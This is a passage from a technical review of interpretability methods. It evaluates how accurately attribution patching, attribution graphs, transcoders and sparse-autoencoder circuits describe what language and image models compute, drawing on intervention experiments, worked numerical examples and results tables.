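Marks and colleagues ran an early single-effect test on Pythia-70M, using 30 inputs of the form "The athlete that the managers like". They patched SAE features and reconstruction errors one at a time, at each token position, and measured the exact change in the model's preference between the singular and plural verb forms. They plotted these changes against estimates from attribution patching and integrated gradients.

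Attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors, though it sometimes underestimated the effect. The main exceptions were the MLP in layer 0 and the residual stream in the first few layers. Integrated gradients were much more accurate there, so Marks and colleagues used them to find their circuits.

Both estimates are direct attributions, so their errors come from the model's nonlinearity. The errors in layer 0 may be large because its MLP dictionary has only about 5 active features per token, compared with 69 to 160 in the later MLP dictionaries. Patching one layer 0 feature therefore probably changes a larger share of the activation, and the error of a gradient estimate grows with the square of the change.

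This can't explain the errors in the early residual stream, where the dictionaries have nearly as many active features as most of the later ones. Those errors more likely arise because the effect passes through more nonlinear layers before it reaches the output. Zhang and Wang found that most of the curvature arises after the patched component, which supports this explanation.

Underestimates are a particular problem for circuit discovery because researchers discard features whose estimated effects fall below a threshold. If attribution patching underestimates the effects of early features, the circuit may leave out the features that detect whether the subject is plural.

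The test covered one type of sentence in a six-layer model. Zhang and Wang found large errors for important components such as attention heads, so we can't assume the estimates would be as accurate in larger models.

### Influence on the output in attribution graphs

The influence scores in an attribution graph are shares, so they do not predict how much the output will change. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested whether ablating features with higher influence scores changes the output more. On 20 prompts, they ablated each feature in turn and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the ablation.

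They then calculated the correlation between the logarithms of the influence score and the KL divergence. Logarithms suit this comparison because the divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the output. If a feature with twice the influence changes the output twice as much, the divergence is about four times as large, and this relationship is a straight line when both quantities are plotted on logarithmic scales.

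Influence scores predicted the divergence best, followed by the weight of a feature's direct edge to the output, and then the feature's coefficient. Adding up the indirect paths therefore provides information that the direct edges leave out, at least about which features matter.

Ablating a CLT feature is more complicated than subtracting one vector, because the feature writes to several layers. Suppose a feature writes one unit to the output of the layer 2 MLP and one to the output of the layer 3 MLP. In the original model, the layer 3 MLP may produce its unit in response to what layer 2 wrote. If so, subtracting one unit at each layer while the model runs lowers the layer 3 MLP's output by two units, one because its input changed and one because of the subtraction.

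Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with "constrained patching". They first calculate what each MLP's output would be without the feature's contribution. They then hold the MLP outputs at these values up to a chosen layer, and let the rest of the model respond normally.

The result depends on the layer where researchers stop, and no choice of layer captures the feature's whole effect. If they stop early, they leave out what the feature writes to later layers. If they stop late, most of the MLPs can't respond to the change, so the experiment is a weak test of indirect effects.

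### Influence between pairs of features

For their pairwise test, Ameisen and colleagues again ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, this time recording the coefficients of later features. They held the MLP outputs fixed from the ablated feature's own layer to two layers later. For each pair, they compared the influence score with the relative change in the later coefficient:

|f̃ⱼ − fⱼ| / fⱼ

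where fⱼ is the original coefficient and f̃ⱼ is the coefficient after the ablation. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two quantities put the pairs in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The average was 0.72.

A correlation of 0.72 means that when we pick two pairs at random, the graph correctly predicts which has the larger effect about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This assumes that the ranks behave like those of two normally distributed variables.

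Part of this agreement may be almost automatic, because the figure of 0.72 covers direct and indirect influence together. If attention is frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another depends only on fixed linear maps, so an intervention is nearly bound to confirm it. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, the informative part of such an experiment is the effect on later features. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B and that B activates C. Inhibiting A will lower B's encoder score almost regardless of whether the graph is right about the rest of the model, so the real test is whether C also falls.

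*DifFRACT* describes a similar test on FLUX.1[schnell], a model that generates an image from a text prompt in four steps. Much of the model processes image and text in separate streams, which exchange information through attention. The researchers built graphs for 86 target features, 51 in the image stream and 35 in the text stream.

In each graph, the researchers selected the 30 features with the most influence on other features. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the MLP output of the original model at one position and measured the change in the encoder scores of the other 29. This gives 30 × 29 = 870 ordered pairs per graph. At least half of these pairs should show no effect, because a feature can't influence earlier layers within a step. They dropped pairs whose predicted and measured effects were both essentially zero.

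| *DifFRACT*, FLUX.1[schnell] | Image-stream targets | Text-stream targets |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation | 0.676 | 0.545 |
| Lowest and highest rank correlation | 0.346 to 0.895 | 0.323 to 0.730 |
| Mean ordinary correlation | 0.769 | 0.744 |

The Pearson correlation is higher than the rank correlation because a few pairs with very large effects dominate it, and the graphs predict those pairs well. The rank correlation gives every pair equal weight. Among pairs with low or moderate predicted influence, measured effects can differ by a factor of ten or more even when the predictions are similar. Researchers can therefore trust the strongest connections in a graph more than the order of the weaker ones.

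Some of this scatter may come from the units. Suppose a source provides 20% of the input to each of two targets, one with an encoder score of 1 and the other with 10. The influence score is 0.2 for both, but removing the source lowers the first encoder score by 0.2 and the second by 2. Ameisen and colleagues divide the change by the original coefficient, which removes this difference, whereas the *DifFRACT* test uses the raw change.

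Computing more of the graph improves the match slightly. On 30 targets, increasing the number of backward passes from 500 to 1,500 raised the rank correlation from 0.658 to 0.691, but also enlarged the pruned graph from 317 nodes to 652.

The researchers repeated the test on two other image models, using 20 image-stream targets at four stages of generation. The median rank correlation was 0.64 for FLUX.1[dev] and 0.57 for SD3.5-medium, compared with 0.69 for the image-stream targets in the original model. Between the start of generation and the last stage tested, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.66 in FLUX.1[dev] and fell from 0.68 to 0.50 in SD3.5-medium. A graph's accuracy can therefore change substantially during generation, even with the same prompt and model.

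These correlations are similar to Anthropic's, even though *DifFRACT* uses ordinary transcoders and a very different kind of model. But the 86 targets came from the researchers' own case studies, so a random sample of features might give different results. Choosing the 30 most influential features also leaves out most of the weak connections, which are probably harder to rank.

### How agreement changes over several layers

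A correlation across all pairs can hide a decline with distance. In another experiment, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to the original model and to the local replacement model that the attribution graph describes. They froze attention in both and recorded how activations changed at each later layer. Attribution graphs rely on the assumption that both models respond in the same way.

The experiments used three kinds of change: adding a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, adding a random vector, and changing an earlier feature. Changing an earlier feature is the most realistic, because a random vector may point in a direction the model hardly uses, and the CLT is most sensitive to the directions of its encoder vectors.

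One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is normalised by the squared length of the true response, a cosine similarity of 0.8 means the error is at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the length of the predicted response. The observed error is close to this minimum, so after one layer the local replacement model gets the response's size about right, and most of the error is in the response's direction.

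Agreement gets considerably worse over later layers. The direction of the response drifts gradually from the true one, but its size can become badly wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation denominators fixed. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream vector longer also increases the denominator, which scales down the next layer's input. Without this correction, a change can keep growing from layer to layer.

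Larger dictionaries had lower reconstruction errors, but they predicted the direction of the response slightly less accurately and its size less accurately. Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction about as accurately as CLTs. Their squared error was lower than that of CLTs after one layer, but with the largest dictionaries it grew slightly faster over later layers.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this decline seems hard to reconcile with the success of most of their interventions on specific mechanisms. One difference is that those interventions were often much stronger than an ablation. To change the model's output, the researchers often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its original value rather than to zero.

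In their graph for the acronym "DAG", inhibiting the feature that promotes a word with "A" in the second position hardly changed the output at a strength of −1, but did at −5. They attribute the small effect at −1 partly to the graph having only one such feature, and partly to the feature acting on the output through other features. The experiment confirms that the feature affects the output, but does not test whether the graph predicts the effect of removing it.

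### Circuits with everything else ablated

In a circuit test, the researcher keeps a set of features C and replaces every other feature with its average value. If m is the measure of the output, the usual score is the faithfulness ratio:

Faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(C) is the average of m when only the circuit varies with the input, m(M) is the average for the full model, and m(∅) is the average for the empty circuit, where everything is replaced with averages. Suppose m measures the preference for the correct verb, and its average is 3.0 for the full model, 0.2 for the empty circuit and 2.3 for the circuit. The faithfulness is then (2.3 − 0.2) / (3.0 − 0.2) = 2.1 / 2.8 = 0.75.

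A score of 1 means the circuit reproduces the model's average preference. The score can exceed 1 if the researcher removes features that lowered the model's preference for the correct answer.

A second measure, completeness, is the faithfulness ratio for everything outside the circuit. It should be close to 0, because if the circuit is complete, the rest of the model can't do the task without it. The completeness score of an attribution graph is a different measure, and it should be high.

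Marks and colleagues calculated both measures on held-out data for four kinds of sentence. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. Removing a few nodes from the model eliminated its performance, but getting the same result with neurons meant removing hundreds of them.

The researchers ablated nodes only from layer 2 onwards, which is one reason not to take these numbers at face value. Features in earlier layers tend to respond to specific words, so a circuit found on one set of sentences would not include the right early-layer features for another. Excluding those layers was sensible, but it means the test leaves intact the layers where attribution patching had its largest errors.

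The nodes also include reconstruction errors, each of which counts as one node even though it is a vector with 512 dimensions. Removing the residual-stream errors sharply lowered the best performance that Marks and colleagues' circuits could reach. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP dictionaries lowered it less.

Circuits small enough for a person to study can have low faithfulness scores. The circuit that Marks and colleagues examined in detail, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. It may well show real steps in the computation, but about four fifths of the model's preference depends on something outside it.

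### Neurons and relevance scores

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* and found that much of the apparent advantage of SAE features over neurons came from what earlier studies had counted as neurons. Those studies had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons inside the MLP. When Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP instead, the circuits were about 100 times smaller.

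With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits still needed somewhat more nodes than the SAE circuits. This difference disappeared when Arora and colleagues switched to the attribution method RelP, which runs the model normally but changes how the backward pass treats each nonlinear step. RelP holds attention weights and normalisation denominators fixed, as in an attribution graph, and applies a special rule to the activation function.

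Llama's MLPs use the function SiLU(x) = xσ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. RelP treats σ(x) as a constant. At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88 and the output is 1.76:

| Method | Slope at x = 2 | Predicted change from setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 1.09 | −2.18 |
| RelP | 0.88 | −1.76 |
| Exact effect | | −1.76 |

The rule gives the exact effect of setting this function's input to zero, because 0.88 is the slope of the line from the origin to the function's current value. Integrated gradients would approach the same answer but need several steps. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes for integrated gradients and one for RelP.

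Llama's MLPs also multiply pairs of activations together. The ordinary gradient estimates for the two factors add up to twice the true effect of removing both, as in the earlier example of f₁f₂. RelP halves the gradient at each multiplication, which makes the total correct. But if both factors are 1, removing just one lowers the product by 1, while RelP's estimate of the drop is 0.5.

Arora and colleagues selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each task and tested the circuits on 40 others. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP also found slightly better circuits than integrated gradients for SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but not for SAEs trained on the residual stream. On neurons, RelP still did better than integrated gradients when the researchers gave it only the original sentences, without the versions in which the subject's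 number had changed.

Arora and colleagues also tested edges. They took the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, ranked the connections between them, and removed the weakest. Keeping about 100,000 edges was enough to reach over 80% faithfulness. They describe this as 10% of the candidate edges, but they also say there were up to 500,000 candidates, which would make it 20% or more.

RelP gave the best edges when the gradient could not pass through intermediate MLP layers, so that each edge measured only a direct effect. It did worse when edges included indirect effects, probably because the same influence then counted towards several edges. Edges from integrated gradients also include indirect effects, so some of RelP's advantage may come from excluding them rather than from its rules for nonlinear steps.

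In the edge test, as Arora and colleagues define it, ablation replaces the activations of neurons, and a neuron drops out only after it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. A circuit could therefore score well with many wrong edges, as long as they kept the right neurons in the circuit.

The number of edges also looks large given the results for neurons. A set of 200 neurons has at most 19,900 connections, so if those neurons are nearly sufficient, keeping only the edges between them should give a better score with a fifth as many edges. The comparison is approximate because the figure of 200 neurons comes from paired sentences, while the edge scores use single ones. Still, it suggests that ranking edges was less efficient than ranking neurons for finding a small circuit.

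### Using estimates to choose interventions

If the estimates identify the right features, they should also help researchers change a model's behaviour in a way they choose. Marks and colleagues tried this with a classifier built on Pythia-70M and meant to identify a person's profession from a short biography. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by relying on gender.

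They estimated the effect of each feature on the classifier and found a circuit of 67 features. After reading examples of text that activates each one, they judged 55 of the features to be irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender |
|---|---|---|
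| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% |

The classifier's agreement with gender fell almost to the 50% expected by chance, so the circuit must have contained most of the features that carried gender to the classifier. Choosing features from the circuit by human judgement also worked as well as choosing them using gender labels. These results are good evidence that the estimates identified the relevant features, but they don't show that the estimated size of each effect was accurate, because the researchers removed 55 features at once.

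The *DifFRACT* researchers ran a comparison with stricter baselines. FLUX.1[schnell] often ignores the colour in a prompt if the object usually has another one, so a request for a white stop sign may produce a red one. The researchers suppressed a feature that is active on red areas of the image, together with three other features. They varied only how they chose those three, and generated 240 images for each method. An annotator who did not know which method had produced an image judged the results:

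| How the researchers chose the three extra features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| No extra features | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the words of the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Largest difference from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Without any intervention, 36.2% of the images had the requested colour. Choosing features with the graph did not produce the right colour significantly more often than choosing them by joint activity, but it destroyed the object less often. When the researchers repeated the experiment on the two other models, with an AI model judging the images, the graph's advantage was larger. In FLUX.1[dev], using the graph fixed 81.9% of the wrongly red images and destroyed 7.2% of the objects, compared with 62.7% and 31.3% for joint activity.

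The interventions multiplied each feature's coefficient by −80. An estimate of the effect of removing a feature is of very little use for predicting the effect of such an extreme change. The experiment therefore supports using graphs to find features worth changing, but it doesn't show whether the edge weights are accurate.

Changing neurons with high attribution scores doesn't always change the model's most likely answer either. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, and sorted 23 of the neurons with high scores into six groups. They multiplied the activations in each group by factors between −4 and 4. For five of the groups, this changed the most likely answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For the sixth, which responds to the idea of a state, it did not change the answer.

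### Why a good result on one test may not carry over

Perfect estimates of single effects can still produce a useless circuit. Suppose two features P and Q both have a coefficient of 1, and the output is

m = 1 − ReLU(1 − P − Q)

With features P and Q both present, the output is 1. Removing either one leaves it at 1, because the other is enough. The gradient with respect to each feature is 0, so the estimated effect of removing each one alone is exactly right. But if a researcher therefore leaves both features out of the circuit, the output is 0, and so is the circuit's faithfulness.

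*DifFRACT* reports a similar interaction in an experiment that tried to turn a dog into a cat. Strongly suppressing the dog features removed the dog from 29 of 36 images but produced a cat in only one. Reversing a feature that normally suppresses cats when the prompt is about dogs never produced a cat. Doing both at lower strengths produced a cat in 13 of 36 images. Adding up the separate effects of the two interventions would not have predicted this, even if each effect were known exactly.

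Conversely, a circuit can be faithful even if it was built from inaccurate estimates. The researcher uses the estimates only to rank the features, so doubling all of them would produce the same circuit. In a more realistic case, RelP's rule for multiplication can predict half the true effect of removing one factor and still help find a good set of neurons.

The faithfulness ratio also uses averages over many inputs, which can hide errors on individual inputs. If the full model scores the correct verb above the incorrect one by 2 on one sentence and 4 on another, and the circuit does so by 4 on the first and 2 on the second, both average 3. The faithfulness is then exactly 1, although the circuit is off by 2 on each sentence.

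Good agreement in pairwise tests between features doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of their total effects, because influence scores don't show when effects along different paths cancel out.

A graph whose edges explain more of a feature's score also doesn't necessarily predict interventions better. In the text stream of FLUX.1[schnell], other features accounted for 84% of a target's encoder score on average, leaving out constants, and reconstruction and truncation errors accounted for 3.5%. In the image stream, features accounted for 46% and errors for 30%. Yet the text-stream graphs had a lower average rank correlation with measured effects, 0.545 compared with 0.676 for the image stream.

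## When does an estimate describe the wrong mechanism?

An attribution graph can account for a model's output and still describe a computation that the model does not perform. The dictionaries may skip intermediate steps, or the influence may pass through reconstruction errors that nobody can interpret. A feature may also act by changing attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed. Even without these faults, the graph depends on the researcher's choice of dictionary and on the input.

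### Cross-layer transcoders can skip steps

A CLT feature can write to the output of every later MLP, so an early feature can supply a result that the model itself computes in two stages. In 2026, a group of researchers demonstrated this with a small network whose weights they set by hand. Its inputs a, b, c and d are each 1 or −1, and it checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first MLP has four neurons:

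h₁ = ReLU(a − b − 1), h₂ = ReLU(b − a − 1)

h₃ = ReLU(c − d − 1), h₄ = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a and b differ, either h₁ or h₂ is 1. If they are the same, both are 0. The other two neurons do the same for c and d. The second MLP has a single neuron, which is 1 only if both pairs differ:

out = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + h₄ − 1)

A CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders, trained on all 16 possible inputs, both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second MLP read h₁ to h₄, as the real neuron does. But with a strong enough sparsity penalty, the CLT used no second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features produced the outputs of both MLPs directly from a, b, c and d. Four of them each responded to one of the four inputs on which both pairs differ, like entries in a lookup table.

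We can write a simplified version of this shortcut as

out = Σ ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3)

where the sum runs over the four combinations of signs. This is correct for all 16 inputs, but it has one step instead of two, and an intervention reveals the difference. On the input (1, −1, 1, −1), h₁ and h₃ are both 1, so the output is 1. If we set h₁ to zero, the network's output falls to 0. A graph based on the shortcut has no connection from h₁ to the output, so it predicts no change.

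The researchers attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to one layer, the concatenated vector has length 1. Writing another vector of length 1 to a second layer increases this only to √2. If the feature's coefficient and the constant inside the tanh are both 1, the penalty term rises from 0.76 to 0.89. A separate feature in the second layer would add another 0.76, about six times that increase. A lookup table needs more features in total, but the penalty applies only to those active on a given input.

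One commenter objected that a single layer can compute this function, so a one-layer CLT could be faithful. The researchers replied that the real circuit has two steps, and that a CLT is meant to show how the model solves the task. Another commenter said that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than 1 and −1. The simplified shortcut fails this test on the input (2, −1, 1, 1), where the network outputs 1 and the shortcut outputs 0. The researchers welcomed the idea but pointed out that two different circuits can agree on every input, just as repeated addition and long multiplication give the same products.

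The evidence from real language models is weaker because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers' CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, whereas per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in all layers. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contributions to the top token in CLT graphs came from the first two layers. We would expect both results if CLTs skip steps, but we would also expect some of this pattern if they work as intended, since a feature that persists through many layers should appear only once, near the start.

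A single case gives more direct evidence. Gemma 2 2B completes the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" from the MIT License, a common software licence, with "sell". The per-layer graph included features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them made the model predict "selling" instead, and a similar intervention worked on a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT graph, which instead suggested that the model had memorised the text.

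The steering results suggest that the CLT graph omits something the model uses. A commenter replied that the graph might be missing only one feature, and the researchers answered that the penalty causes such omissions systematically. They also accept that the CLT could be right in this case and that the intermediate steps could be artifacts of the per-layer transcoders.

Their preferred remedy is to penalise the length of each layer's decoder vector separately, so that writing to two layers incurs about twice the penalty of writing to one. They had not tested it, but a commenter who tried something similar on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers. The penalty may therefore be only part of the explanation. Another proposal is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. This would prevent the longest shortcuts, but a feature could still skip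 steps within its range.

### When influence runs through reconstruction errors

In a sparse feature circuit, error nodes keep the estimated total correct, but the total doesn't show what information those nodes carry. Another group of researchers investigated this in Gemma 2 2B, using public SAEs for the residual stream and sentences such as "The girls that the assistants hate".

When the residual-stream reconstruction errors at the last token before the verb were replaced with their averages in every layer except the last two, the faithfulness ratio fell to 0.13. The features could still respond to the sentence, but the model could hardly choose the right verb.

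The researchers then repeated the ablation while restoring about 25 of the most important features in layers 18 and 19 to their original values. This raised faithfulness to 0.75–0.85, depending on the version of the experiment. So the errors in earlier layers affect the verb largely by helping to produce these features. In an attribution graph, a researcher could trace this route back only as far as the error nodes.

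One possible explanation is cross-layer superposition, in which several layers each write part of a feature. Suppose layers 12 to 17 build up the information that the subject is plural. The SAEs for these layers may not capture the partial versions, so the information stays in the reconstruction errors. It becomes complete enough to appear as a "plural subject" feature only at layer 18.

If the simplest form of this hypothesis were true, restoring the plural-subject feature alone would be enough. It wasn't, so the researchers revised the hypothesis to involve more features. The errors may instead contain ordinary features that the SAEs failed to learn. The researchers thought this less likely, because about a dozen SAEs in a row would have to miss information needed for something as common as verb agreement.

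A commenter suggested that removing the errors might push the activations outside the range that later layers normally receive, so that those layers stop working properly. The errors would then matter without carrying any information about the subject. The researchers replied that replacing the errors with their values from a sentence whose subject has the other grammatical number moves the model towards the other verb form, which is hard to explain unless the errors carry that information. The commenter agreed that this made the explanation much weaker, but thought both effects could be present.

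The restoration experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, since the errors affect the features in layers 18 and 19 under each of them. To test for cross-layer superposition, the researchers tried to train a crosscoder, a dictionary that describes several layers with one set of features. They didn't get a usable one because too many of the features were never active.

### What fixed attention leaves out

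We can write down exactly what an attribution graph misses by holding attention weights fixed. Suppose feature i is at an earlier position s, and feature j reads an attention head's output at position t. If we leave out normalisation, the derivative of feature j's encoder score with respect to fᵢ is

aₜₛ(eⱼ · Mvᵢ) + κaₜₛ(eⱼ · Mxₛ − Σᵣ aₜᵣ eⱼ · Mxᵣ)

As before, aₜₛ is the attention weight and M is the head's OV matrix, and κ is the rate at which the feature raises the attention score from t to s. The first term is the one in the graph. The second compares what the head copies from s with what it copies on average. The average matters because a softmax makes the attention weights add up to 1, so any extra attention to s reduces the attention to other positions.

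Suppose aₜₛ = 0.4, eⱼ · Mvᵢ = 2, κ = 1 and the feature's coefficient is 1. Position s supplies eⱼ · Mxₛ = 6, and each of the other positions supplies 1, so the head contributes 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 to the later score. These are the effects of removing the feature:

| Method | Change in the later encoder score |
|---|---|
| Attention held fixed | −0.8 |
| Full derivative | −2.0 |
| Exact effect | −1.41 |

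The graph misses almost half of the effect. The full derivative includes the missing term but overestimates it, because the softmax is not linear over a change of this size.

For some prompts, the missing term is the most important part of the explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original attribution graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output. That edge is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model attended to "Sally" rather than to another word.

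Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this problem by splitting attention scores into contributions from pairs of features. If we linearise normalisation and write the residual vectors at both positions as sums of SAE features, the score becomes

Σₐ Σ_b fₐf_b s(a, b) + terms for constants and reconstruction errors

where a runs over the features at the query position, b runs over those at the key position, and s(a, b) is the contribution of a pair when both coefficients are 1. This resembles the weight-based score that Liu and Deng used, but it includes the coefficients and uses the normalisation from the actual input. The terms add up to the attention score exactly.

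In the "Sally" example, the important heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on the first "Sally", but only in the calculation of attention scores for selected heads. When they suppressed the features strongly enough, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on 3–10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention weights of the remaining heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

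The method also confirmed an earlier guess about antonyms. Haiku completes the French version of "The opposite of 'small' is" with "grand". The original graph had edges from smallness features to largeness features but didn't show what reversed the meaning. The new analysis found heads whose attention depends on "opposite" features at the query position. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model predicted synonyms of "small" instead.

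A researcher also needs to know which heads are responsible for an edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph, because two features several layers apart can influence each other through a huge number of different chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues therefore place an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between neighbouring layers. The contribution of head h to the edge from feature i to feature j is then

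fᵢfⱼ aₜₛ(vⱼ · M_h vᵢ)

where aₜₛ and M_h belong to head h. The formula uses the later feature's decoder vector instead of its encoder vector, so it measures how much the head writes in the direction of that feature. This may differ from the head's contribution to the feature's encoder score.

Their solution also loses the main advantage of transcoders, because an edge through an MLP may again apply to only one prompt. They tried transcoders for attention layers and SAEs on attention outputs, but reconstruction errors accumulated across layers and dominated the graphs.

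A position's attention score also doesn't fully explain its attention weight, because the weight depends on the scores at other positions too. With only two positions, one with a score of 5 gets almost all the attention if the other has a score of 0, but only half if both have a score of 5. Kamath and colleagues can examine the scores at every position, but they have no automatic way to find the pairs of features that stopped the model from attending somewhere else.

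Constants and reconstruction errors can also account for part of an attention score, so the named feature pairs may explain only some of it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead finds features directly in the space of queries and keys, and measures how much of each attention score they leave unexplained.

### Two dictionaries for the same model

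Two dictionaries trained on the same activations can have different features, and therefore give different graphs of the same model. Li measured this with TopK SAEs for layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M. Six training runs started from different random seeds, and another two shared a seed but used different data orders.

To compare runs A and B, Li wrote each feature vector of A as a combination of a few vectors of B:

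D_A ≈ D_B S and E_A ≈ R E_B

where the matrices S and R contain the weights of the combinations. The Jacobian J is the same for both runs because it belongs to the model, so the virtual weights of A should be

W_A = E_A J D_A ≈ R(E_B J D_B)S = R W_B S

We can score this prediction by

1 − ‖W_A − R W_B S‖² / ‖W_A‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting that every weight is zero scores 0.

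| What Li compared | Score |
|---|---|
| All features of A, each matched to at most one feature of B | 0.22 |
| All features of A, written as combinations | 0.57 |
| Only active features of A, all features of B available | 0.85 |
| Only active features of A, only active features of B | 0.47 |

The low score for one-to-one matching means that the runs mostly divided the same information differently. Only 20% of A's decoder vectors could each be described by a single feature of B.

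The fall from 0.85 to 0.47 matters most for attribution graphs, because these graphs contain only active features. An active feature of A may correspond partly to features of B outside the top 32. Those features are missing from B's graph, although B's full matrix of virtual weights contains their connections. Changing the order of the training data caused almost as large a fall (0.34) as changing the seed (0.38).

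Li found that adding back the tenth of B's inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, compared with 11% for a random tenth. But in SAEs with 16,384 features each, a tenth is about 1,600 features, roughly 50 times as many as are active at one position. Adding just a few features that narrowly missed the cutoff therefore wouldn't make the two graphs agree.

The score of 0.85 gives some support to the virtual weights, since random combinations scored lower for every pair of runs. But both predictions use the same Jacobian, so the score mainly measures how well each dictionary's feature vectors can be expressed in terms of the other's. It does not show that either dictionary divides the computation into the steps the model uses.

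### The same feature in different contexts

Even with one dictionary, a feature can affect the output in different ways on different inputs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They then compared the directions of these changes across contexts for each feature. If a feature always promotes the same tokens, the changes should point in roughly the same direction.

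They first selected features that help the model retrieve which country a city is in. These should have relatively stable effects, because the relation between Paris and France doesn't depend on the prompt. They tested three kinds of SAE, including one called Matryoshka BatchTopK, and considered only features with measurable effects in at least eight contexts:

| City and country features | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka BatchTopK |
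|---|---|---|---|
| Enough contexts | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One consistent direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| Effects mostly within a few dimensions | 14.0% | 36.3% | 30.3% |

In one group of features, fewer than 1 in 400 had effects in one consistent direction. The other group contained 239 features that were active in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a made-up rule. Only three of these had effects in one consistent direction, and another three had effects within a few dimensions.

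These features can be important even though their effects are inconsistent. In a task where the model must give the label that the prompt assigns to certain words, removing nine TopK features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. A feature that helps the model copy a word has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the output must vary.

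The feature's decoder vector is fixed, so nearly all of this variation comes from how the later layers respond. A graph for one prompt may correctly show that a feature promotes "apple", but labeling it an apple feature would misdescribe what it does. Averaging over many prompts would largely cancel these effects.

The exact proportions depend on how Hoang and colleagues measured consistency. They compared only the directions of effects, so a tiny effect counted as much as a large one. They also removed features from the SAE's reconstruction instead of from the original activation, which left out ε in both runs. The later layers therefore received unusual activations, and they might have responded more consistently to the original ones.

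### Do circuits recur across inputs?

If single features have different effects on different inputs, the circuits built from them may differ as well. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, on five models with up to 4 billion parameters. (Michael Li, the first author, is not the Li who compared training seeds.)

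For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they took the units with the highest attribution scores as that example's circuit. The task circuit contained every unit that appeared in at least half of these example circuits. They measured consistency as the average share of an example's circuit that belonged to the task circuit. To measure specificity, they compared how much accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit with how much it lost when they removed other tasks' circuits.

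In Gemma 2 2B, they ran these tests with three kinds of unit:

| Unit | Share in the task circuit | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 91–100% | about none |
| MLP neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The extra loss is a percentage of the model's original accuracy on the task. Circuits of heads and MLPs recur across examples, but they are not specific, because many of the same MLPs are necessary for every task. Feature circuits are much more specific, but each example uses mostly different features. They do about as well as neuron circuits while using roughly a tenth as many units (226 features compared with 2,242 neurons on average).

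Some of this inconsistency is expected, because science questions cover many subjects and a question about rocks should not involve the same features as one about animals. The two sets of science questions had among the lowest shares, and addition had the highest (41%). But variety of subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because logic problems also had a very low share even though they all use the same few words.

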